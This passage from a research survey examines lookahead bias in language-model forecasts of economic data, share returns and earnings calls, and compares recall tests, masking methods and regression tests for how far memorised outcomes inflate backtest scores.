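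Claude made the opposite mistake more often, giving an old figure when a newer one was available. When the researchers told it to be less cautious, it improved on construction spending, but on consumer prices it gave even more figures that had not yet been published and became less accurate overall.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found better recall for unemployment than for GDP, and for recent years than for earlier ones. But their accuracy figures differ widely. GPT-4o's average error for the first print of GDP growth was 0.15 points over more than thirty years, while Claude's root mean squared error was 1.36 points in the 1990s and 0.55 in the 2010s. The difference in error measures is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

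Crane and colleagues noticed the difference and suggest that it comes from the models or the prompts. The model clearly matters. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B nearly the same questions, its average error for GDP growth was 0.48 points, three times GPT-4o's. The prompts may matter too. Lopez-Lira's team told its model to answer from its recollection of facts, while Crane's team told Claude to use all its powers of analysis, which may have encouraged it to work out an estimate. Neither team tried the other's prompt, so nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

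### Repeats on newer models

On the multiple-choice test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 got 76%, DeepSeek-V3.2 54%, GPT-4o 50% and Llama-3.3-70B 43%, while guessing gets about 27%. GPT-4o did much worse than in the earlier study, but this test is harder. It includes many facts from after GPT-4o's cutoff, leaves out values that barely changed from the month before, and uses wrong answers that differ from the right one by only about a typical month's change.

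In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) ran a cruder test on 15 models, several of them from 2026. Jia gave each model only a date, asked up to 20 times which way the market then moved, and looked for the month after which recall collapsed. For the twelve models that could recall anything, this month ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of the twelve have an official cutoff, and for five of those seven, recall ended three to eight months before it. For example, GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is December 2025, but its recall ended in June 2025.

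Newer results on individual share prices differ widely. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that models correctly answered 85% of questions about prices between January 2022 and June 2023. *MacroLens* (2026) tested five models on the closing prices of individual shares on dates up to June 2025. GPT-5.1 declined all 200 questions, and Gemini-3-Flash came within 5% of the true price on only 8.5% of them. The later dates may explain part of the difference, since a model may have seen little or no text about them.

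### A failed recall test doesn't prove ignorance

GPT-5.1's refusals could mean that it doesn't know the prices or that it avoids quoting them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat the result of every recall test as a lower bound on what a model has memorised. A model that gives correct values more often than luck or guesswork would explain has memorised them, but one that fails might still have given them in answer to a different question.

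When they gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values of the S&P 500 and asked what the next one "was", it got the direction right 81% of the time before the cutoff. When they asked it to "forecast" the next value from the same two numbers over the same period, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator who had tried only the second wording would have found no sign of memorization.

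Asking a model whether it knows the answer doesn't solve this problem. Qian and colleagues let models mark each answer as known or as a guess. GPT-5 marked only 38% of the values as known, yet it answered 61% of the others correctly. For example, it marked Intel's closing price for January 2021 as a guess but picked the correct $55.51. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose correctly 59% of the time but marked only 5% of its answers as known. If an evaluator removed every question that GPT-5 marked as known, much of the remaining backtest would still be contaminated.

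*EconCausal* (2025) asks models questions based on published economics papers and checks whether they can name the paper. The commercial models it tested correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 22.7% of the papers, but a model that can't name a paper may still have learned its findings.

A successful recall test doesn't show that the model used its memory when it made a forecast. Jia gave models economic data with and without the date and compared their market forecasts. Llama-3.1-70B could recall market outcomes, but adding the date made no detectable difference to its forecasts of crises. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* also distinguishes between remembering an outcome and using that memory in a forecast, and proposes a statistical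 test of whether a model's apparent forecasting success depends on recall.

### Can a backtest still reveal skill?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that once a model has seen the results, we cannot tell from its outputs how well it would have forecast them otherwise. Their argument uses two sets of parameters: θ, the model's actual parameters, and θₜ, the parameters it would have had if the developer had trained it in the same way but only on text up to the as-of date t.

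1. The evaluator wants to know Y*, the answer that a model with parameters θₜ would give.
2. Nobody has that model. The evaluator sees only y, the answer of the model with parameters θ, possibly after telling it to ignore later information.
3. Such an instruction doesn't change θ. It changes how the model uses θ, in a way that an outsider can't observe.
4. For every possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it. So without further assumptions, Y* could be any of the possible answers.

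So y is compatible with every value of Y*. Suppose a model answers that the United States would not enter a recession in 2023. The model with parameters θₜ might have given the same answer, because employers were still hiring. Or it might have predicted a recession, as many economists did, and the answer differs only because the tested model memorized what happened in 2023. The evaluator sees the same output in both cases. A wrong answer is no more informative, because it may be a forecasting error or a repetition of economists' 2022 forecasts, which were also in the training data. The proof also applies when evaluators try many prompts or developers train a model to "forget" a period, as long as they check only its outputs.

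The proof is sound, but its conclusion is so strong because it assumes nothing about how θ and θₜ are related. Economists often estimate things they can't observe by making an assumption and defending it. An evaluator could assume that a model is equally skilled just before and just after its cutoff, and treat any drop in accuracy after it as the effect of memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues similarly draw on outside knowledge when they tell GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and take its "implausibly high accuracy" as a sign that the instruction failed. So a backtest inside the training period can support a claim about skill only with such an assumption, which the evaluator should state.

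### Tasks that hindsight doesn't change

The problem disappears if the model would give the same answer with either set of parameters, because then y = Y*. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call such tasks future-invariant and suggest checking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next.

Copying names, dates and reported figures out of a document usually passes this check, as do counting words, splitting a text into sentences and identifying its language. Forecasting fails it, as does judging whether a text is optimistic, which of its points are important, or whether two documents are similar in an economically meaningful way.

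Some tasks that look like copying require judgement. Listing the risks mentioned in a company's 2007 conference call requires deciding what counts as a risk, and the model has been trained on text that shows which worries came true in 2008. Even when the task is only to copy a growth rate from an old report, the model might give a revised figure it has memorised instead of the original figure on the page. A researcher can check for this by comparing a sample of the model's answers with the documents.

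## Earnings calls: pandemic risks named too early, and companies recognised without their names

Hindsight can change which risks a model treats as important, so its list of risks can reveal that hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) built a test on this idea in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, using earnings calls, in which a company's managers present the latest quarter's results to investors. Researchers often give transcripts of these calls to language models to forecast share prices, credit ratings or investment. The test gave a model a forecasting task rather than recall queries, and looked for answers that nobody could have given at the time.

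### Warnings about COVID-19 in autumn 2019

They picked 1,000 calls at random from September to November 2019 and took the first 2,000 characters of each opening speech. The model was Meta's Llama-2 70B Chat, whose main training data end in September 2022. In the prompt, they gave the company's name and the date of the call, told the model to consider only information available by then, and asked for the company's potential risks in 2020.

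The model mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of the answers, although that name did not exist until February 2020. Forecasting skill can't explain this, because even someone who expected a pandemic could not have known its name. For a call that the video company Zoom held on 5 September 2019, the model listed a webcam security flaw from that summer, which it could legitimately have known about, and the COVID-19 pandemic. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the instruction to ignore later information, the share of answers that mentioned COVID-19 rose to 12.2%.

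Sarkar and Vafa also looked for subtler leaks by asking the model about risks for 2019 in 1,000 calls from autumn 2018. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers about 2019 and 8.0% of those about 2020. With "supply chain" added to the search, the shares were 19.7% and 26.6%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the explicit mentions. The share of answers that mentioned supply chains without a pandemic or outbreak rose only from 17.5% to 18.6%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. The results therefore give little support to Sarkar and Vafa's interpretation that the model's knowledge of the pandemic also made it mention related risks more often.

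### Picking the winners of close elections

The test assumes that some things cannot be foreseen from a given body of information. Sarkar and Vafa write the result of an event as

Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best possible forecast from the information available at the as-of date, and ε is the part that nobody could have foreseen. A legitimate forecast cannot be correlated with ε, so they define lookahead bias as any such correlation. Usually an evaluator can't measure it, because nobody knows μ. Very close elections are an exception, according to Sarkar and Vafa. If each candidate had about an even chance, the result is almost entirely ε, and a model that regularly names the winner must have later information.

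They collected 732 contested races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, with biographies of the top two candidates from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. They asked the base version of Llama-2 70B, which Meta had not trained to chat, which candidate was more likely to win, and told it to use only information from before election day. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

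This evidence is weaker than the mentions of COVID-19, because a race that ended close may not have looked close beforehand. Suppose polls put one candidate 5 points ahead, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the final margin is 2 points either way, the chance that the favourite won is 69%, so a forecaster without hindsight could do nearly as well as Llama-2. If the margin is half a point, the chance is only 55%, so the closest races are the best evidence.

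The biographies in the prompt may also have leaked some results, because Ballotpedia updates its pages after elections and a current page may state who holds the seat. Sarkar and Vafa say that they downloaded the biographies, but they don't say whether they used versions from before each election.

Both tests, like recall queries, can detect the use of later information but can't rule it out. They also need a known surprise, preferably one with a distinctive name. An evaluator checking forecasts for 2017, a calmer year for most companies, has no obvious word to search for. For this reason, Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that such tests can't reveal the full extent of memorisation. The 6.8% figure also doesn't measure how much hindsight would improve a forecasting score.

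### Replacing company names with "Blahblahblah"

Removing a company's name from a text might keep a model from recalling what happened to the company. Researchers like this remedy, called masking, because it lets them keep using the best models on old data. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried masking on news headlines with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021.

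They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad news for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They repeated this with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah". Their program also replaced the names of up to 20 of the company's products, found in a Google database, because a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple. It missed some clues. In one headline about Microsoft, it removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left in the game title Halo Infinite.

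The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs. The p-value is for the difference between the two returns.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
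| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, trading on the masked headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because GPT-3.5 could have memorised what happened next. They attribute the result to a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the text. They reason that memory of the next day's share price can only help, so distraction must have reduced returns by more than memory raised them.

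One of their examples is the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal". GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan when the name was visible, but good news when it was masked. Allergan's shares immediately rose 6%, so the masked answer was correct for a one-day bet. But the deal collapsed six months later, and the shares fell 15%. GPT-3.5 may have learned about the collapse in training, and this may have influenced its answer when the name was visible.

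If so, the distraction was a form of hindsight. Glasserman and Lin use "look-ahead bias" only for knowledge of what happened immediately after the news, so they assume it always helps. If the term covers any effect of later information, it can also lower a score.

Distraction can also come from legitimate knowledge, which a model still has when it reads news from after its cutoff. Glasserman and Lin think most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, because the advantage of masking was no longer statistically significant after the cutoff. The results for the Thomson Reuters headlines, which are about large companies, don't fit this explanation well. Their advantage from masking doubled after the cutoff, from 3.1 to 6.2 basis points, and lost significance because the later period had only 314 trading days, compared with 1,695 before.

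### Removing numbers, places and dates as well

Engelberg and co-authors proposed a more thorough kind of masking in 2025, which they call entity neutering. A language model replaces anything that could identify the company, such as names, numbers, places and dates, with placeholders and then paraphrases the text. A second model then tries to guess the company. The two models repeat these steps until the second one fails.

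Engelberg and co-authors tested the procedure on more than 500,000 financial news articles. Once the articles were neutered, ChatGPT and other models could identify the companies no better than chance. When a model couldn't identify the company, it found the same sentiment in the original and neutered articles more than 90% of the time, and both versions predicted share returns about equally well. The researchers treat any remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on lookahead bias, which would be small on this evidence.

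Lopez-Lira and colleagues got a less reassuring result with earnings calls. They applied entity neutering to chief executives' opening statements from 2006 to 2023 and asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year. One masked statement reported that sales "were up number_a%", that a large order for "location_x" had been delayed, and that a change in the tax laws had helped earnings. GPT-4o correctly answered that it came from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. The masked text still contained clues, including the phrase "design centers", which is what Ethan Allen calls its shops, and the tax change, since Congress had cut corporate taxes in December 2017.

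GPT-4o identified the largest technology companies even more reliably. The table shows the percentage of calls for which each part of its answer was correct.

| Company | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| Meta | 100 | 73 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 62 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 94 | 50 | 2 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 92 | 59 | 7 |
| Tesla | 86 | 39 | 4 |
| Amazon | 85 | 31 | 4 |

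Among other companies, GPT-4o named 66% of the large ones, 41% of the medium-sized ones and 31% of the small ones.

The low figures for quarters probably understate how well GPT-4o could identify them. If it had guessed the quarter at random for each Meta call whose year it got right, it would have got both right about 18% of the time, rather than the actual 2%. A likely reason is that companies discuss a quarter's results during the next quarter, so GPT-4o and the researchers may have labelled the same call differently. For Apple, the two labels usually agree, because its financial year starts about three months before the calendar year.

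Sarkar and Vafa had found something similar with simpler masking. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of 100 calls after they removed only its name, and in 61% after they also removed its products. It was right more often when they gave it more of the call. They also removed all years and month names from another 1,000 calls spread over 20 years, and GPT-4's guesses of the year still had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year.

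Masked companies are harder to identify from short texts. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked single headlines about the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o named the right company only 7.5% of the time. That is five times the rate for picking one of those companies at random, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

### Two conditions for a valid mask

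Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider masking valid only if it meets two conditions:

1. The masked task is future-invariant, so hindsight no longer changes the answer.
2. The model still does better on masked questions than a simple baseline, such as guessing. Some skill is still detectable.

The second condition is necessary because a mask can remove too much. If a model does no better than chance on masked calls, it may be a poor forecaster, or the text may no longer contain anything useful. The two conditions conflict because the details that help a forecast can also identify the company. For example, a report that a smartphone maker saw weak Chinese demand in late 2018 is useful for a forecast but points to Apple. If the mask leaves only that some company saw weak demand, the report no longer identifies Apple, but it is also of little use for forecasting.

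Even a mask that meets both conditions may change the task. Success on masked calls shows that a model can forecast from masked calls, but its forecasts may differ from those it would have made from the full text without hindsight.

Evaluators usually check the first condition by asking the model to name the company. But a model that can't name the company can still benefit from hindsight, so failing this check doesn't show that the text is safe. Suppose a masked call from December 2019 is clearly about an airline, and a remark about the trade dispute with China roughly dates it. A model that knows what happened to air travel in 2020 can predict a terrible year without knowing whether the airline was Delta or United.

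Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried to remove such clues by having GPT-4o reduce each headline to one sentence about its likely economic effect. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that a firm might gain revenue from new consumers in an unnamed place. From these sentences, GPT-4o predicted whether the seven technology companies' shares would rise or fall that day with an accuracy between 50.7%, barely better than chance, and 58.2%. But it still identified Apple from 46% of the sentences about it, and it could often tell the industry. For consumer companies before the cutoff, it chose the right one of five industry groups 62% of the time.

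A model can recognise a masked company without having memorised what happened to it next, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues go too far in treating recognition as proof that a mask has failed the first condition. When they gave GPT-4o a month's masked headlines about one company at a time, it named the company in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% from after it, even though its training data could not have included the later outcomes.

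### How defenders of masking reply

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) makes the same distinction between identifying a company and remembering its returns, but warns that masking a company's name does not hide which company it is. In its test, commercial models built to make decisions had to pick the company behind masked news from four candidates. They were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company had.

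*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) masks companies in a simulated portfolio to stop a model from buying Apple just because it sees the name, but concedes that other leaks may remain. Defenders of entity neutering can reply that the Ethan Allen statement was not a fair test. The full procedure continues until a second model can't identify the company, so if GPT-4o had been the second model, the statement would have gone back for more masking. This reply addresses recognition but not the airline example, where the model can use hindsight without the company's name.

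Masking seems to work better on trading data than on long texts. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests models as stock traders, gave ten frontier models the same masked data as its trading agents and asked them to identify 200 combinations of share and date. Their success rates were close to chance. With five guesses per share, the best model identified the right share 10.2% of the time, and no model identified both the share and the date, to within seven trading days, more than 1.5% of the time.

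Masking worked less well on earnings calls. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from a call that a company will later have to correct its published accounts. The model still recognised companies after masking, and it predicted nearly as well from the company's name alone as from the full transcript. An evaluator who saw only the score for the full transcript might have concluded that the model was detecting evasive language.

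### What a mask costs

A company's name is also legitimate information, and removing it can make an uncontaminated forecast worse. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 layoffs, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good sign at a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. After masking, both companies' announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

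To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues used calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, where memory of the results can't help. They asked the model to estimate from each call how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company within twelve months. Its estimates were better with the original text than with either of two masked versions, one of which used entity neutering. In a regression that included both original and masked estimates, the masked ones added no significant predictive power.

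They then asked the model to score ten separate credit risks and quote its evidence. Part of the lost accuracy came from cases where masking removed the evidence or led the model to quote a different passage, but about 59% came from cases where the model quoted the same passage and judged it differently. Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of it than keeping places or other details.

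Wu and colleagues also compared these calls with calls from the year before the cutoff and found little sign of lookahead bias. The comparison probably had little power to detect it, because the model had to predict downgrades over the twelve months after each call. For a call in October 2023, at the end of the earlier period, almost all of those months fell after the cutoff. On average, the training data could have covered only about half of the twelve months.

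Their stronger finding is that the original text also had an advantage after the cutoff. They therefore dispute that the difference between original and masked results measures bias alone. With Glasserman and Lin's distraction effect included, the difference has three parts:

original score − masked score = lookahead bias removed + information lost − distraction removed

Here a higher score is better, and lookahead bias means only memory that helps. If masking removed all the bias and there were no distraction, the difference would overstate the bias because masking also removes information, so it would still be a valid upper bound. But distraction makes the difference smaller, and so does any bias that remains in the masked text. For the Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, the difference was −3.1 basis points, which can't be an upper bound on a bias that only raises returns. The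 small difference that Engelberg and co-authors found could therefore mean that there was little bias, or that these effects largely cancelled out.

Researchers who still use masking can show how much it changes their results. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses a model to score analysts' reports with both the company's name and the analyst's target for the share price masked, with only one masked, and with neither masked. If a finding appears only when the company's name is visible, the model may be drawing on memorised information about the company, or masking the name may have removed useful context. Repeating the comparison on reports from after the training cutoff helps to distinguish these explanations.

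## The Kodak headline and how much of a stock forecast is memory

Masking is meant to keep a model's memory out of its forecasts. A newer approach leaves the text unchanged, measures the memory with a separate question, and checks whether the forecasts are better where the memory is stronger. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, introduce it with the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", from 28 July 2020. The US government had announced a $765 million loan to the old film company, and its shares rose by more than 200% that day and by another 318% the next.

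Gao and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether this headline was good or bad for Kodak's share price in the short term. It answered "good", with a confidence of 1.0, because the loan improved the company's prospects. A sensible reader in 2020 might have said the same. But Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in conference slides that the model also gave the right direction without the headline. Given only the company's name, its stock exchange abbreviation and the date 29 July 2020, it put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

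### A recall query for every headline

One example can't show whether the model used its memory when it read the headline, so the test repeats both questions for tens of thousands of headlines. The recall query allows three answers: up, down or unknown. The evaluator reads the model's probability for each of them from a single reply and computes two numbers:

recall strength = P(up) + P(down)

recalled direction = P(up) − P(down)

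For Kodak, the recall strength and the recalled direction are both close to 1. If the probabilities were 0.5 for up, 0.3 for down and 0.2 for unknown, the recall strength would be 0.8 but the recalled direction only 0.2. The model would usually answer up or down rather than unknown, but with only a weak preference for up.

The evaluator scores each headline forecast as +1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad), and asks the recall query about the day on which the result falls, not the day of the headline. A regression then combines them:

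return = φ × forecast + η × recall strength + δ × (forecast × recall strength) + company and date effects + error

The company and date effects remove each company's average return and the market's average move that day. A forecast one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, goes with a return that is φ points higher when recall strength is 0 and φ + δ points higher when it is 1. If the model reasoned only from the headline, its memory of the following day should make no difference, and δ should be zero. A positive δ means the forecasts work better where the model gives a definite answer about what happened.

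### When a positive coefficient means memory

The formal argument starts from Sarkar and Vafa's division of a result into μ, the best possible forecast at the time, and ε, the part nobody could have foreseen. Gao and colleagues assume that a contaminated forecast equals μ + γRε, where R is recall strength and γ is the extent to which the remembered result gets into the forecast. Among cases with the same R, the result then rises, per point of forecast, by

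(σ²μ + γRσ²ε) / (σ²μ + γ²R²σ²ε)

where σ²μ and σ²ε are the variances of the two parts. This slope is 1 if γR is zero, and greater than 1 if γR lies between 0 and 1.

For δ to be positive whenever memory affects the forecasts, recall strength must also be unrelated to how much the text reveals about the result and to the size and direction of the surprise. The slope must also not fall as recall strength rises, and this condition can easily fail. If the surprises have 100 times the variance of the foreseeable part, which is plausible for daily share returns, the slope is 5.5 when γR is 0.09, 2.0 when γR is 0.5, and back to 1 when γR is 1.

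Jingyu He (2026) points out in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that a model that remembers every result perfectly has the same slope as one that remembers nothing, so δ can be zero even under the worst possible contamination. The June 2026 version of *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* excludes perfect memory by assumption and suggests checking the slope separately at different levels of recall.

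This matters less for the headline forecasts, because they can only be −1, 0 or +1. Memory can make them right more often but can't make them larger, so their slope should keep rising. For forecasts of a number, such as next quarter's inflation, a δ of zero is much less reassuring.

### Headlines and earnings calls

Gao and colleagues applied the test first to Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023, and then to earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. For the calls, Llama read the start of a transcript and predicted whether the company would invest more, on a five-level scale from −1 to +1. The actual outcome was the company's investment two quarters later, as a percentage of its assets. For Amazon's call in April 2020, for example, the recall query was about whether Amazon's investment rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020.

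| | Headlines and next-day returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of the forecast, ignoring recall | 0.209 points | 0.547 points |
| Effect when recall strength is 0 (φ) | 0.141 points | 0.534 points |
| Additional effect when recall strength is 1 (δ) | 0.162 points | 0.512 points |
| t-statistic of δ | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| Standard deviation of recall strength | 0.415 | 0.126 |
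| Average recall strength | 0.414 | 0.028 |

The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. So the evidence of memory is strong for headlines and borderline for earnings calls. For headlines, δ hardly changed when Gao and colleagues also controlled for the probability that Llama gave to its chosen forecast, so the model's confidence alone doesn't explain the result.

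The paper reports that for headlines, one standard deviation of recall strength adds 0.067 points to the forecast's effect of 0.209, an increase of 32%. For earnings calls, it adds 0.065 points to an effect of 0.547, an increase of 12%. But the 12% overstates the role of recall in a typical call. Llama answered "unknown" with near certainty for most calls, so average recall strength was only 0.028. Multiplying this average by δ gives 0.014 points, less than 3% of 0.547. The same calculation for headlines gives about a third of the forecast's effect.

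### A definite answer can be wrong

Recall strength measures how readily a model gives a definite answer, even if that answer is wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the recalled direction alone predicted returns. In the half of the sample with stronger recall, a fully certain "up" was associated with a return 0.306 points higher than no recalled direction. In the other half, the recalled direction did not predict returns.

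This shows that Llama remembers something, but not much. About a fifth of the next-day returns in the sample were gains or losses of roughly 2.6% or more, and another 30% were between about 1% and 2.6% in either direction. If the direction Llama recalled were always right, its coefficient would therefore be at least about 0.8. The actual coefficient was 0.306, so many of Llama's definite answers must have been wrong.

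Models also differ in how readily they guess. In *NumLeak*, a study of how well models recall public statistics, Kotawala (2026) asked for monthly values of financial series that don't exist. Three Anthropic models declined all 180 times, while five models from other developers gave a number 295 times out of 300. An evaluator therefore can't rank models by recall scores alone, because a model that remembers more may still score lower if it declines to answer more often.

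### Recall fades before the cutoff

Llama's average recall strength for headlines was 0.88 in 2020, 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and practically zero in 2024. Gao and colleagues describe this as a collapse at the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, but most of the fall came earlier. Qian and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the model on economic facts. Developers can also train a model to answer "unknown" about recent dates, which may explain part of the decline.

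Gao and colleagues then repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024. Llama's training data contains no results from after its cutoff, so δ should disappear. The t-statistic on δ was only 1.06 for the headlines and 1.35 for earnings calls.

The effect of one step of the headline forecast doubled after the cutoff, from 0.209 points to 0.436, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If memory had been helping before the cutoff, the forecasts should have become less accurate afterwards. The market or the mix of headlines may have been different in 2024. Memory may also have made the forecasts worse before the cutoff, through something like the distraction that Glasserman and Lin found with GPT-3.5.

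For earnings calls, the effect more than halved, from 0.547 points to 0.230, although by the regression's estimates memory explained less than 3% of it. This comparison is rough, because the later regression adjusted for industry instead of company and covered only three quarters. Still, an evaluator could not have used δ in either case to predict how the forecasts would do on new data. δ is better evidence that memory is present than of how far a backtest score will fall.

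### Busy news days

A more basic objection is that heavily covered events may be both better remembered and easier to forecast. Newspapers write more about large stories, so the model remembers them better, but those stories may also have clearer headlines and move share prices further. δ would then be positive even if the model never used its memory. Llama's recall was by far the strongest in 2020, for example, when the pandemic also caused unusually large price swings, so a forecast with the right direction would have coincided with larger returns.

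Gao and colleagues reply that coverage would still make some headlines easier to forecast after the cutoff, so δ should have stayed positive in 2024. This reply is weaker than it looks because recall strength in 2024 averaged about seven millionths, and variation on that scale is a poor guide to which events got heavy coverage. The 2024 sample was also only a twelfth the size of the pre-cutoff one. A more informative test would sort companies by their recall strength before the cutoff and check whether Llama forecasts better from 2024 headlines about those with the highest recall strength.

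The earnings calls give some reason for concern, because recall strength still predicted companies' investment after the cutoff (t = 2.92). Llama's training data can't have included those investment figures, so the tiny differences in its answers probably reflect lasting differences between companies, such as how well known they are or how much they usually invest.

Jingyu He suggests asking the recall query about the wrong company or date. If those answers produce the same δ, the regression is picking up general prominence rather than memory of a particular result. Another suggestion is to remove the part of recall strength that company size, past volatility and the amount of news can predict, then rerun the regression with what is left.

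The recall query also differs from the forecasting question. A model may reproduce Kodak's jump when prompted with the date but not use it when forecasting from the headline, or the headline may trigger recall that the date alone doesn't. To test whether memory affects the forecast, He proposes making each forecast twice, once from the full headline and once with the company's name masked. If including the name moves the forecast towards the recalled direction, memory is probably affecting the forecast.

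### The earlier measure and missing probabilities

In the paper's December 2025 version, Gao and colleagues applied Min-K%, the membership-inference score based on a text's least expected tokens, to the forecasting prompt, with no separate recall query. This measures whether the model has seen the headline, and they reasoned that a model that had seen it had probably also seen articles about what happened next. An increase of one standard deviation in this score added 0.077 points to the forecast's effect, close to the later figure of 0.067.

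But the two versions lead to different conclusions about skill. With the old measure, the forecast had no significant effect of its own once the regression included the product term, while with the new one it keeps an effect of 0.141 points (t-statistic 7.55). Another reason to prefer the new measure is that in Gao and colleagues' earlier version, the extra accuracy on familiar headlines came from the smallest fifth of companies, and δ was negative for the rest. Memory should have produced the opposite pattern, because models recall large companies' share prices better.

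The new measure is also easier to compute. The old one needs the probability of every token in the prompt, which OpenAI doesn't provide, whereas the recall query needs only the probabilities of the answer. Open models and some commercial services provide these. For other models, Gao and colleagues suggest asking the same question repeatedly, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and counting how often each answer appears. With 100 repetitions, the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6. That is accurate enough for a one-word answer, but testing 91,357 headlines this way would take over nine million queries.

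Counting correct answers works less well as a measure of memorization when the answers are numbers. Kotawala trained a small open model on invented monthly values and tested it on 30 of the months. In one run, the model ranked the true value above the other candidates for 29 months, but when asked for the value, it answered correctly for only 5. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have badly underestimated how much the model had memorized.

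### Subtracting what the model remembers

Another way to deal with memory is to remove it from the forecasts. *Recall Residualisation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes asking the model directly for the past values and fitting a line that predicts its forecasting signal from its answers. The evaluator subtracts this prediction from the signal and checks whether the remainder still correlates with the actual results.

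Here is an invented example with four monthly share returns, in percent. The best-fitting line predicts the signal as half the recalled return.

| Month | Actual return | Recalled return | Model's signal | Predicted from recall | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| February | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| March | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| April | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

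The model's signal has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual returns. Subtracting the recalled values leaves a remainder with a correlation of 0.45, because it removes the memorized distinction between good and bad months. Some apparent skill is left because the signal also separates the very good month from the mildly good one, which the recalled values don't.

The paper applied this to five frontier models and four public datasets. Correlations of up to 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less. Kotawala got a similar result by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 how favourable the mood in the US stock market was in a given month, with no other information. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's actual return, which fell to 0.02 after subtraction.

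These drops aren't conclusive, because the arithmetic makes a large drop almost inevitable. Suppose the model in the example had recalled all four returns exactly. The remainder is constructed to be uncorrelated with the recalled values, so it would also be uncorrelated with the actual returns. The same would be true of any other signal, including honest forecasts an economist made at the time. In general, if recalled and actual values have a correlation of ρ, the remainder's correlation with the actual values can't exceed √(1 − ρ²). Sonnet's recall of the market return had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual return, so the limit was 0.24 whether or not the signal reflected forecasting skill.

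Sonnet's mood scores had no skill to lose in any case, because a date alone gives a forecaster nothing to reason from. The result confirms that a model's memory can affect its answer even when it isn't asked for the remembered number. It doesn't show how much of a forecast based on real news comes from memory. Kotawala also calculates the most that memory could explain of a published result, but concedes that this upper limit neither establishes a leak nor rules one out.

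*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses a related control. It builds a portfolio from what the model remembers of past currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. This control has the same problem, because the better the model's memory, the more genuine skill the control removes. Subtraction is therefore most useful when recall is patchy. When recall is nearly perfect, a remainder of zero doesn't show whether the model has skill, and the evaluator needs data from after the training cutoff.

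### Larger models and broader averages

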